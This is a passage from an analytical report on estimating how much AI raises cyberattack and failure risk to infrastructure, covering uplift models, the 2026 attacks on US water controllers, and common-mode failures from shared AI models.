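The researchers also divide the added harm among the factors. As with causes that are all needed, the shares can add up to more than 100%. In the example, undoing any one of the three increases would cut the harm by $11.25 million, so the three cuts total $33.75 million, although AI added only $23.75 million. Murray and colleagues therefore compare the logarithms of the increases, which add up to the logarithm of the total increase, and find that each factor accounts for a third.

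AI companies' own thresholds often cover just one of the factors. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks, and an early OpenAI draft used a doubling of an operator's productivity. Cheaper attacks may well lead to more attempts, but the harm also depends on how many succeed and how much damage each one does. xAI's threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage is closer to what a regulator would want, because it refers to the harm itself.

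### The baseline without AI

The SaferAI team based its estimates for a world without AI on incident statistics, case studies, and reports from police and security companies, mostly from the previous two or three years. An outside expert reviewed each of the nine models, and the team usually accepted the expert's changes.

They published the full calculation for one scenario, ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees, and it shows how many assumptions a baseline can contain. The team started from about 700 partners of ransomware gangs worldwide, a guess based on the size of a few gangs. They assumed that 200 of these were teams of about ten people, 40% of those teams targeted firms of this size, 40% of those both stole and locked data, and 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a range from 1 to 40.

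The number of attempts was harder, because sources disagree about what an attempt is. One counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would be about 160,000 a year for each criminal. It had probably counted every email or scan. The team settled on 200 serious attempts per group per year, with a range from 75 to 500. With a 6.4% chance of success and damage of about $0.8 million, the baseline is

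10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The researchers checked this scenario by scaling up its ransoms to all ransomware criminals, which gave about $600 million a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis had reported $813 million for 2024. The agreement is encouraging, though the scaling assumes that every criminal earns roughly the same.

The team also had to assume that AI gave attackers negligible help in the period their statistics cover. They point out that as late as May 2024 the model GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in a standard hacking benchmark. But several of the inputs come from reports published in 2025, when Guo and colleagues found real attackers using language models. If AI had already raised some of these figures, the baseline is too high, which makes the estimated uplift too low.

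### From benchmark scores to uplift

To estimate uplift, the researchers used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts to estimate each factor's value if attackers had an AI that could do every task up to a given point in the ranking.

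Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. Each made 50 judgements, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. For each judgement, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers in a session led by skilled forecasters and made all 50 judgements again.

This took so much work that the experts covered only the ransomware scenario above. For the other eight scenarios, including both on electric utilities, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

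To check the simulated experts, the researchers had them estimate the ransomware scenario too. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and the increase in total harm estimated by the human experts was in places more than ten times larger. The utility results might therefore have been much higher with human experts, although nobody knows which group was closer to the true values.

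Converting a real model's score into a level of difficulty also loses a lot of information. The best result on BountyBench at the time was five solved tasks, which the researchers had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the model as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, even though it had solved the 41st. The estimates for "current AI" are based on this simplified model.

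The table gives the simulated experts' results for the ransomware scenario. Each cell has the most likely value, followed by the range that contains 90% of the estimates.

| Factor | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
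| Recovery cost per success | $0.65 million (0.3–1.5) | $0.70 million (0.28–1.84) | $0.76 million (0.38–1.53) |
| Total harm per year | About $102 million | $103 million (9 million–1.7 billion) | $196 million (30 million–2.9 billion) |

The first total is a simple product and the other two come from the simulation, so the similarity between $102 million and $103 million isn't evidence that AI had no effect. The ranges are more informative. With the AI of October 2025, the top of the range for total harm is about 200 times the bottom. AI has improved a lot since then, so the last column is probably closer to conditions today.

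### Two scenarios for electric utilities

In both utility scenarios, a state hacking unit prepares to cut off electricity during a future crisis. The smaller target is a regional US utility with about 500,000 customers, tens of thousands of whom lose power for hours or days. That is roughly the scale of the outage caused by the Moore County shooting. The larger target has seven to nine million customers, about a million of whom lose power. A day without power for them would total 24 million customer-hours, about as much as the whole country loses to ordinary outages in a month.

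Murray and colleagues present these results as charts and draw conclusions only about their direction. In both scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raises the expected harm above the baseline, and an AI that solved both benchmarks would raise it further. The number of attacking groups grows more for the large utility than for the small one, but the number of successful attacks grows less. This may be because AI encourages more groups to try large targets, whose defences still stop most of them. According to the simulated experts, the AI of 2025 couldn't help much with the hardest technical work of attacking the large utility, but an AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could.

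The charts also understate the uncertainty. Their error bars cover only the middle half of the estimates with AI, and the charts compare these estimates with a single average baseline, as if that baseline were known. The baseline for blackouts caused by hackers in North America isn't known, because there were none in about 26 years.

Even so, that record is a useful check on any model of this kind. Suppose a modeller assumed that ten state groups each made one serious attempt a year on the North American grid, with a 5% chance of success. That implies a blackout every two years on average, and the chance of 26 years without one would be about one in 440,000, so the assumptions can't all be right. With a 1% chance of success, the expected rate is 0.1 blackouts a year, and the chance of 26 years without one is about 7%. If AI then raised the number of groups, the attempts per group and the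 success rate by half each, the rate would be 0.34 a year, or about one blackout every three years.

The record limits only the product of the three factors. Ten groups with a 1% chance of success each fit the record as well as one group with a 10% chance, but AI could help attackers by very different amounts in the two cases. The record also can't distinguish groups that are unable to attack from groups that are holding back, because a group that keeps its access in reserve makes almost no attempts.

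*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cyberattacks, for which modellers have breach reports and tests on real targets, with biological attacks, for which nobody can check the estimates against attacks that have never happened. The ransomware scenario belongs with the cyberattacks, but state sabotage of an American utility is closer to the biological case.

Neither scenario is much use to a small water utility. The researchers left out amateur hackers attacking infrastructure because they judged such attacks unrealistic, but by August 2026 federal agencies were warning that AI had sharply reduced the skill needed to attack water and power controllers. The method also works poorly for attackers who are new to a target, because if the baseline number of amateurs is zero, multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and say that choosing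 a realistic number of new attackers is a different problem from estimating an increase in existing ones.

### Seven scenarios out of nine

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm. The largest relative increase was for amateurs who trick businesses into paying false invoices. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor of the four was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought more attempts would attract more police attention.

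In the other two scenarios, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the harm. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the decrease comes from how the model handles ranges. For quantities such as damage, it calculates the average as

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

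Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $10 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. The average is $23.5 million. If a simulated expert estimating the damage with AI keeps $10 million as the most likely figure but narrows the range to between $5 million and $20 million, the average falls to $10.8 million. AI would seem to have more than halved the damage, although the expert's best guess is unchanged. The same effect could hide some of the uplift in the utility scenarios.

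Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They recommend using the results at most for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first. That caution seems especially right for the utility scenarios, which rely on simulated experts and a baseline based on few cases.

### Objections to the models

Multiplying the chances of separate steps can give a badly wrong answer if the steps are linked, as with the causes of the Iberian blackout. Suppose half of all utilities are poorly secured, so that an attacker has a 90% chance at each of three steps, and half are well secured, with a 10% chance at each step. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. The true average success rate is 36.5%, because an attacker who passes the first step is probably inside a poorly secured utility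 and will probably pass the others too. Murray and colleagues guard against this by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. Here the right answers would be 50%, 82% and 89%, which multiply to 36.5%. Such chances are hard to estimate, especially for someone filling in 50 estimates.

The model has no similar protection for links between the four factors. For example, if attacks on utilities became very profitable, more groups would attempt them. SaferAI's researchers accept this and say they could add such links with copulas. But experts would also have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might do more harm than leaving the links out.

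Defenders can change the result just as much. In the opening example, AI raises the yearly harm from $10 million to $34 million. If utilities cut the attackers' success rate to 2.5%, half its original level, the harm would be $11.25 million, even with all the extra groups and attempts. The SaferAI models hold defences constant because the researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, gives that expectation some support. It finds that AI strengthens both sides but that the costs may favour attackers, and that the longer-term effect depends on who can get the best tools and the computing power to run them. The models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI, so effective safeguards would lower the estimates too.

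The most fundamental objection is that the researchers should have asked the experts directly how much total damage to expect. Experts who know a model well can consider that profits attract attackers and losses make defenders spend more, while a fixed formula leaves out both. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the formula, so using it hides their disagreement.

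SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people answering one broad question may have different attacks in mind. A single total also doesn't show where the harm comes from or which defence would reduce it most. The researchers concede that combining the narrow answers may lose any accuracy gained by asking them, and they would like to use both methods and compare the results. That comparison would be more useful than further argument, since neither side has shown that its method predicts losses better.

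*Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, comes closer to the direct method. In 2025, before Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, GovAI surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters about worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. It asked them to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite tools. Under that supposition, the median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, and the median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Because these figures depend on the supposition, they are not a forecast, and the survey was a pilot.

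The answers vary a good deal whichever question researchers ask. One of SaferAI's nine experts gave a value with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift from a more capable AI. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which develops a way to test simulated panels, describes an earlier study in which such panels' ratings matched people's only moderately. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that groups of human experts also disagree with one another, so a simulated panel that matched one group perfectly might still be wrong.

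Rare, very large losses are the hardest to include. Murray and colleagues accept that a few extreme attacks may account for much of the expected damage, and that experts can't easily allow for these when they estimate an average. They suggest modelling extremes separately, which would matter for cases like the blackout costing $100 billion in GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*

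### Checking the estimates against events

The best argument for putting numbers on uplift is that we can check them against events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage while recorded losses stay the same. Health care's failure records allow such a check. About 14 cyberattacks a year disrupt care at US hospitals. A tenfold rise would be obvious within a month or two, and the record to September 2026 already rules it out for attacks that became public. By the formula in the first section, a 50% rise would take about three years to detect, and the AI would be very different by then.

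Dollar losses are harder to use. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reports that earlier estimates of the world total differed by several orders of magnitude, and sets out to narrow that range. It also recommends watching for signs that don't depend on costs, such as AI-written code in malware samples, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the labour market for fraud.

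### Tests of planning attacks on industrial systems

Newer tests measure directly what AI can do. In October 2026, the security company Frenos reported testing ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 of which asked for a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among models whose weights anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

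If Frenos divided the 2,520 attempts evenly, each model made 252, which is too many for chance to explain a gap between 30% and 90%. The models therefore probably do differ, but Frenos didn't name them, so nobody outside the company can compare these results with other tests or find out which products utilities should worry about. The setup was simple, and Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas said better supporting software could have raised the scores, so the results are more likely to understate than overstate what the models can plan.

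But the models only had to plan. Frenos gave them information about the possible targets and asked them to work out the steps towards an objective. A real attacker would have to collect that information, carry out the plan on working equipment, and avoid being stopped by staff. Suppose an AI's plan is right 90% of the time, but the attacker then has a 20% chance of getting in, a 25% chance of controlling the equipment, and a 50% chance of causing an outage before operators switch to manual control. The attack would succeed about 2% of the time. Tests on simulated networks measure more of these steps because the model has to carry out the attack, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists the data from them as one of the advantages of modelling cyberattacks.

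Even a perfect test of every step would give only the probability of success per attempt. To estimate incidents per system-year, an analyst also needs the number of attackers and how often each one tries, which tests don't measure. The choice of targets matters as well, because criminals look for the easiest systems, which may not be the ones a laboratory tested.

A high score also isn't the same as uplift. If attackers could already plan as well without AI, an AI with a 90% success rate wouldn't help them. Sabin's account of the tests gives no results for people working without AI. Murray and colleagues say the ideal evidence would be controlled studies comparing attackers with and without AI, but such studies are expensive, can't include state hacking units, and measure only the AI that exists at the time.

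The first section used an invented rate of 0.004 takeovers per system-year for 400 small water systems. Suppose the eight takeovers came from 40 serious attempts, and investigators found that eight of the 32 failed attempts failed because the attacker couldn't work out a plan. An AI that planned perfectly could then add at most eight takeovers, doubling the rate to 0.008, even if it had scored three times as high as earlier models on a planning test. If the same AI also persuaded new attackers to try, raising the number of attempts to 120, and the same 40% succeeded, the rate would be 0.024, six times the original. Most of that increase would come from the extra attempts, which a planning test doesn't measure.

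## The 2026 attacks on US water controllers

In late July 2026, attackers locked staff at water utilities in several states out of the PLCs that run pumps and valves, and some coverage linked the attacks to AI. The attacks are a good test of base rates because there is an official count, the size of the sector is known, and they can be compared with an earlier campaign.

### From the April warning to the July lockouts

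The FBI and five other federal agencies published the first warning on 7 April. They wrote that since at least March a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting controllers in local government, water and energy, and that some victims had lost money or had to interrupt operations. They thought the attacks had escalated because of the hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel.

On 22 July the agencies widened the warning about Rockwell Automation controllers to include those made by Schneider Electric, Siemens and possibly others. By then the attackers had also altered a controller's program at one site to override the instructions that kept equipment within safe limits. Some changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so operators would not have known that anything was wrong.

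The lockouts began five days later. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued with EPA on 30 July, reported incidents at utilities in at least seven states since 27 July. Staff could no longer monitor their equipment, and in some cases could not control it. Some utilities reported a loss of pressure, and there was some flooding. The harm depended on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. On the same day, CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. State officials said the attackers had targeted more than 30 systems in Minnesota, according to McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026).

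The first national count came in late August. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA observed malicious activity in July against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the sector, and that at least 12 states reported being targeted. Most of the activity involved controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) adds that many had no firewall in between. Contractors had installed some of these modems without documenting them, so a utility could be exposed without knowing it.

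CISA also said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. It gave no number for "significant", so its statement may be consistent with the reports of flooding and lost pressure. If the threshold were a loss of supply to 1,000 customers for four hours, as in the first section's example, the published accounts would not show whether July had no such events or several.

### Where AI enters the official account

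On 19 August the NSA and four other agencies published their advisory about AI-written scripts. The table compares it with the earlier warnings.

| Warning | Controllers | Activity | Attacker named | AI mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April, updated 22 July | Rockwell, then also Schneider Electric and Siemens | Disruption, altered programs | A group affiliated with Iran | No |
| FBI and EPA, 30 July | Rockwell only | Lockouts, lost pressure, flooding | None | No |
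| CISA, 30 July | Any exposed controller | Lockouts, boil-water notices, manual operation | None | No |
| 19 August | Siemens | Reconnaissance and development of tools | None | Yes |

The official evidence therefore links AI to the activity the agencies described in August, but not to the July lockouts. The August advisory doesn't mention the lockouts. The FBI had seen lockouts only on two older series of Rockwell controllers, while the AI-written scripts were for Siemens models. The agencies judged that the attackers using these scripts were studying their targets and preparing for later disruption.

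The coverage blurred this distinction. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, Sabin (2026) wrote that the script targeted a device that had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. That is true of PLCs in general, but not of the Siemens models in the July lockouts. The same confusion affects the British power plant shutdown, because the main reason to suspect AI there was a possible link to the American water attacks.

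The attackers could plausibly have run the campaign without AI, though a lack of evidence doesn't rule out its use. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the group's servers with Siemens and published its findings on 30 November. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the researchers concluded that the attackers needed no custom malware and had probably used the same commercial software as the utilities' own engineers.

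Evidence that the group uses AI appeared in the autumn. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) summarises a November report by the security company Recorded Future, which found that the hackers had moved from personal chatbot accounts to AI tools on their own servers. The group was still targeting controllers on 30 October. In December, *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) also reported that researchers had evidence of Iranian hackers using AI for attacks on infrastructure. These findings make it more likely that the group had some help from AI by July, but a hacker who uses a chatbot doesn't necessarily use it for every attack.

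### Naming the attackers

The April warning noted a resemblance to earlier attacks by CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the 2023 takeover at Aliquippa, but didn't say that the same people were responsible. Neither notice of 30 July named anyone. A day later, investigators had still not publicly attributed the Minnesota attacks, according to a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. On 20 August, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) described them only as suspected Iranian work.

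The attribution is now firmer, though not for the whole campaign. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) identifies CyberAv3ngers as the group behind a sustained campaign against water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. IntelFusions lists five server addresses from that research, and all five also appear in the FBI's lists from April and July. This connects CyberAv3ngers to the activity in the April warning and its update, but Unit 42 may have started from the FBI's lists, so the match is not independent confirmation. The match also doesn't establish who carried out the lockouts, because the FBI published no addresses with its notice of 30 July.

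The group's own claims can't supply the missing information. *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), an earlier US advisory, notes that CyberAv3ngers had falsely claimed to have compromised several infrastructure organisations in Israel. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) describes a publicity operation that posts screenshots and issues threats before attacks. A press database would therefore overrepresent this group's attacks relative to those of a group that wanted to stay hidden.

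### The July count as a rate

More than 100 systems out of 152,000 is about 0.07% in a month, or one system in 1,500. Multiplying that by 12 would not give a reliable yearly rate, because the agencies describe July as a surge. The choice of denominator changes the result even more.

| Denominator | Number | Share targeted in July |
|---|---|---|
| All public water systems | 152,000 | 0.07% |
| Community water systems | 50,000 | 0.2% |
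| Community systems with a serious weakness visible from the internet, if 9% have one | About 4,600 | About 2% |
| Systems with an exposed controller, if there were 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

The last two rows are illustrations. The 9% comes from the scan by EPA's Inspector General, which covered mostly large systems and looked for weaknesses of all kinds. The 1,000 is invented, because the published accounts of the July count don't include the number of exposed controllers, which is the right denominator. A system whose controllers can't be reached from the internet had almost no chance of being one of the 100, so including it understates the risk to exposed utilities. A manager who has just found an undocumented modem on a pump should think in terms of 2% or 10%, not 0.07%.

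The numerator is uncertain too. CISA counted "internet-exposed systems", which could mean utilities or pieces of equipment, and one utility can have several exposed controllers. SecureWorld's headline refers to utilities. CISA also described the systems as targeted, while Paganini wrote that they "got hit" and CPO Magazine that they were "affected", which are very different events. On one day in November 2025, according to IntelFusions, nine of the group's servers sent 4,423 probes to 16 organisations. An analyst could count that day's activity as 4,423 attempts, 16 attempts or one attempt.

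The same problem prevents a direct comparison with the 2023 campaign. Attackers took over at least 34 devices in the US water sector in that campaign, but the 2026 figure of more than 100 is the number of systems that attackers targeted. If they gained control of a third of those systems, the two campaigns were about the same size.

The events were not independent either. About 30 of the 100 were in Minnesota. If Minnesota has about 1,000 community water systems, the average for a state, attackers may have targeted roughly 3% of them within days, about 15 times the national share. The FBI noted that several victims had similar network setups from outside suppliers. This may have let the attackers repeat one success many times, which would make the lockouts partly a common-mode failure. In an estimate of how often such campaigns happen, the July attacks count as one event rather than 100.

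The boil-water notices are the easiest effect to compare with ordinary failures, although CISA did not publish their number. EPA's incomplete count for 2021 averages about 336 notices a month. One notice from each of the 100 systems would have added 30% to that monthly count, and ten notices in total, which may be closer to the truth, would have added 3%. A monthly count of 336 typically varies by about 18 in either direction by chance, so ten extra notices would not stand out. If the real national total is above 100,000 a year, as Kentucky's records suggest, even 100 notices would have added about 1%.

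These notices would also be indistinguishable from ordinary ones in EPA's counts, which have no category for attacks. Sabin's August article describes them as precautionary, as most ordinary notices are.

These comparisons suggest that the July attacks added little to the ordinary interruptions in water supply, but they don't show that the next campaign will be as mild. In October, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at more than 700 French shops, causing fires and food losses that IntelFusions puts in the tens of millions of euros. France attributed that attack to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard to which CyberAv3ngers probably belongs. Recorded Future had not independently connected the group's servers to the French attack.

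### Exposure, war or AI

On one reading, exposed controllers and poor passwords caused the attacks and AI changed little. The agencies wrote in July that they were not reporting a new vulnerability and that the attackers chose targets opportunistically. The 2023 campaign had exploited the same kind of lapse, controllers left on the open internet with factory passwords, before language models could have helped much. The group also prepared for a long time. IntelFusions reports that it had controlled one of its servers since January 2024 and later assembled more than 65.

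The weaknesses existed before AI, as people who favour this reading often say. That doesn't show that AI added nothing, since an attack may need both an old weakness and a new script. The controllers had also been exposed for years, so something else must explain why the attacks came in 2026.

The war is the most obvious possible explanation for the escalation. The 2023 campaign began weeks after the Israel-Hamas war started, and the agencies linked the 2026 escalation to the hostilities with Iran. Two campaigns are a small sample, but a state group that prepares access in advance and uses it during a conflict would produce this pattern with or without AI.

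On the other reading, AI matters mainly for its effect on future attacks. The agencies wrote in August that AI was sharply reducing the skill and time needed to attack controllers. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might once have had to buy the equipment or study its manuals first. If that work now takes much less time, groups that could never have attacked a water system before can try. The Iranian group's pace is consistent with this. Between March and June 2026, it added tools for a new type of industrial system to one of its servers about once a month. But these included commercial products that anyone can install, so the pace is weak evidence that AI helped.

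In the August advisory, the agencies described the scripts but not who was writing them. If it was the same Iranian group, AI had saved time for people who were already capable of such attacks, and some of the AI-assisted attacks would have replaced ones they would have carried out anyway. If it was newcomers, AI had probably increased the number of attackers. Identifying who wrote the scripts would do more to show which is true than another count of targeted systems.

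The difference affects future rates. Suppose one campaign of July's size happens every three years, and 4,600 systems are exposed. Each exposed system then has a 0.7% chance of being targeted in a given year, or about once in 140 years. If AI brings in enough new groups to cause one campaign a year, the chance rises to 2.2%, or once in 46 years. The utility should disconnect its controllers in either case, but a government deciding how much to spend on restricting AI models needs to know which rate is right.

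### Evidence that would separate the readings

The most direct measure is the number of separate groups that attack water and power controllers each year. If AI is lowering the skill required, that number should grow, and some of the new groups should have no state backing. If exposure and war explain the attacks, the same few state groups should keep appearing. Because the numbers are small, detecting a rise from three groups a year to six would take almost four years by the formula in the first section.

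Comparing makes of controller would be faster. The agencies reported AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers, but not for the Rockwell models in the lockouts. Investigators could count monthly intrusions per 1,000 exposed controllers of each make, before and after the scripts appeared. Suppose the rate rose from 10 to 12 for Rockwell and from 4 to 10 for Siemens. The war would affect both makes, so the extra rise of four per 1,000 for Siemens would be a first estimate of what the scripts added. The estimate would be too high if attackers had switched from Rockwell to Siemens, and too low if the August warning had led Siemens owners to secure their equipment. It would also miss any help that AI gave to attacks on both makes.

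A war should concentrate attacks on the countries involved and their allies, whereas attacks that have become easier to carry out should spread to countries that are not in conflict with Iran. The evidence so far fits the war explanation better. Between August and October, Recorded Future saw servers linked to the group scanning or trying to break into firewalls in Bahrain, Israel, Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. But this evidence covers only one state group, which would choose its targets for political reasons however good its tools were, so telling the two explanations apart requires data on all attackers.

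The useful evidence about the July lockouts is on the attackers' servers, where dated files could show whether the group's AI tools were running before 27 July and whether anyone had used them on Rockwell controllers. If not, the etiologic and excess fractions for the lockouts would both be zero. If so, AI would be part of the cause, but the excess fraction could still be zero, because the group had prepared for more than two years and might have attacked that week anyway.

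The clearest warning would be attackers with no record of such attacks reaching utility controllers behind firewalls and strong passwords, because poor security could not explain their success. Investigators would notice this only if they recorded how well each victim was protected, as well as the number of victims.

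## AI as an operator of infrastructure and as a load on the grid

AI can also cause failures without an attacker, either by making mistakes as it runs equipment or by adding to the load on the grid. The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2028 misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. The forecast covers AI in any system that senses and controls physical equipment, including operational technology, robots and drones. Gartner's example is a power grid where a badly configured model mistakes high demand for instability and cuts off whole regions.

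Gartner published the forecast in a press release that gave no probability, method or minimum shutdown size. Critics cited by the trade site CybersecAsia object that security vendors can easily amplify such predictions in their marketing.

### What past rate the forecast should be compared with

Wam Voster, the Gartner analyst behind the forecast, expects the cause to be something like a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal. Such mistakes already shut down national services without AI, and one outage in November 2026 fits the forecast in every other respect. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States after a flood of data on its network disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of its 22 control centres (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). The flood came from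 a newly installed router, and airlines cancelled nearly 20,000 flights (Richardson, 2026, *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*).

This ground stop was only the second nationwide one since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The earlier one, in January 2023, followed an outage of the system that sends safety notices to pilots, described in ClickOrlando's *FAA cites NOTAM system outage for nationwide flight pause*. Two events in 25 years is a rate of 0.08 a year for one service in one country.

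Gartner's forecast covers many more services. The G20 has 19 member countries, and if each has five national services (power, water, telecoms, aviation and payments), there are 95 services that could shut down. At the American aviation rate, that would mean 7.6 shutdowns a year, or about 14 between the forecast and the end of 2027. That rate is probably too high for most services, since American aviation was chosen as the example only because it had just failed. At a tenth of the rate, the chance of at least one shutdown in the period would still be 76%.

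The forecast therefore depends mostly on how many of these shutdowns will involve AI. If AI's configuration were part of the cause in 5% of them, the chance of at least one would be 51% at the higher rate and 7% at the lower one. The 5% is a guess, but there is reason to think the share is small, at least for electricity. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an IEA survey in which only 23% of grid operators used AI in daily operations such as load forecasting, although Gartner writes that modern power networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time. The operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that only advises them.

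Scoring the forecast also requires deciding what would make it true. "By 2028" could mean before 2028 starts or before it ends. A "shutdown" could mean anything from a region losing power for ten minutes to a country losing it for a day. A workable test might require that a million people lose service for at least an hour, that no attacker is involved, and that an official investigation finds the failure would not have happened without the AI's faulty configuration.

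The last condition is the hardest to apply. On 18 November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, took down much of its network. According to the company's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection system. The network copied the file to all its machines, where it exceeded a size limit and crashed the software. The file was an input to an AI system, but the AI made no wrong decision. Some people would call this misconfigured AI and others an ordinary software bug. If a failure like this stopped a national payment system in 2027, both groups could claim to be right about the forecast.

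### Errors per task, weighted by severity

Comparisons between AI and the people or software it would replace are usually made in errors per task, but the two may not perform the same number of tasks. Suppose an operator adjusts the chlorine dose ten times a shift and errs once in 1,000 adjustments, or once every 100 shifts. An AI controller that makes 500 adjustments a shift and errs once in 2,000 has half the error rate per adjustment, but it makes 25 errors in the same 100 shifts. Most of them may be tiny and corrected a minute later, so the comparison should also weight each error by the harm it does.

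Medical devices illustrate the limits of the available counts. Of the 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by 2024, manufacturers had recalled 60 (6%) at least once, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. But a recall may fix a fault that affected one scan or 100,000, and the remedy is often a software update. The share of devices recalled therefore can't be compared with the share of diagnoses that doctors miss. A comparison would need the number of missed findings per 1,000 scans for both AI devices and doctors. Similarly, the AI Incident Database lists a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a stroke, but it doesn't count the operations in which surgeons used the system safely, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

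### Half the errors, but all at once

Even a correct error rate can mislead if one AI model runs many sites. Suppose 100 water plants run by human operators each have a serious failure on one day in 100, and the failures are independent. The plants would have about 365 failures a year in total, but ten or more would fail on the same day only about once in 36,000 years.

Now suppose all 100 plants install the same AI model, and each plant fails on only one day in 200. Four fifths of these failures are independent, and the rest come from a fault in the shared model that stops every plant at once. The total falls by half, to about 183 failures a year. But the shared fault occurs on one day in 1,000, so all 100 plants fail together about once every 2.7 years.

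Whether the region is better off depends on how much worse each failure is when all 100 plants fail at once. Suppose an isolated failure causes 1,000 customer-hours of lost service, because neighbouring plants can lend crews and water tankers. Suppose also that when all 100 fail together, each failure causes 10,000, because no plant has a crew to spare.

| | Human operators | Shared AI model |
|---|---|---|
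| Isolated failures a year | 365 | 146 |
| Failures a year in shared events | Practically none | 36.5 |
| Total failures a year | 365 | 182.5 |
| Customer-hours lost a year | 365,000 | 511,000 |

The AI halves the number of failures but increases the harm by 40%. The two options would be equally harmful if a failure in a shared event did six times as much harm as an isolated one.

A one-year trial would probably miss a shared fault. None occurs in about seven years out of ten, and in those years the AI appears to have cut the harm by 60%. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one day in 1,000 takes 3,000 days without a shared fault, or more than eight years. Adding plants wouldn't shorten the trial, because 100 plants running the same model still provide only one observation a day of whether a shared fault occurs.

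The region could reduce the risk by installing updates at a few plants first, which would also have limited the CrowdStrike outage. It could also use two models from different suppliers, so that a fault in one stops only 50 plants. Using two suppliers helps only if they don't depend on something in common. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) records that on 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, from four competing companies, all had outages at once. A utility that used one of them as a backup for another could have lost both.

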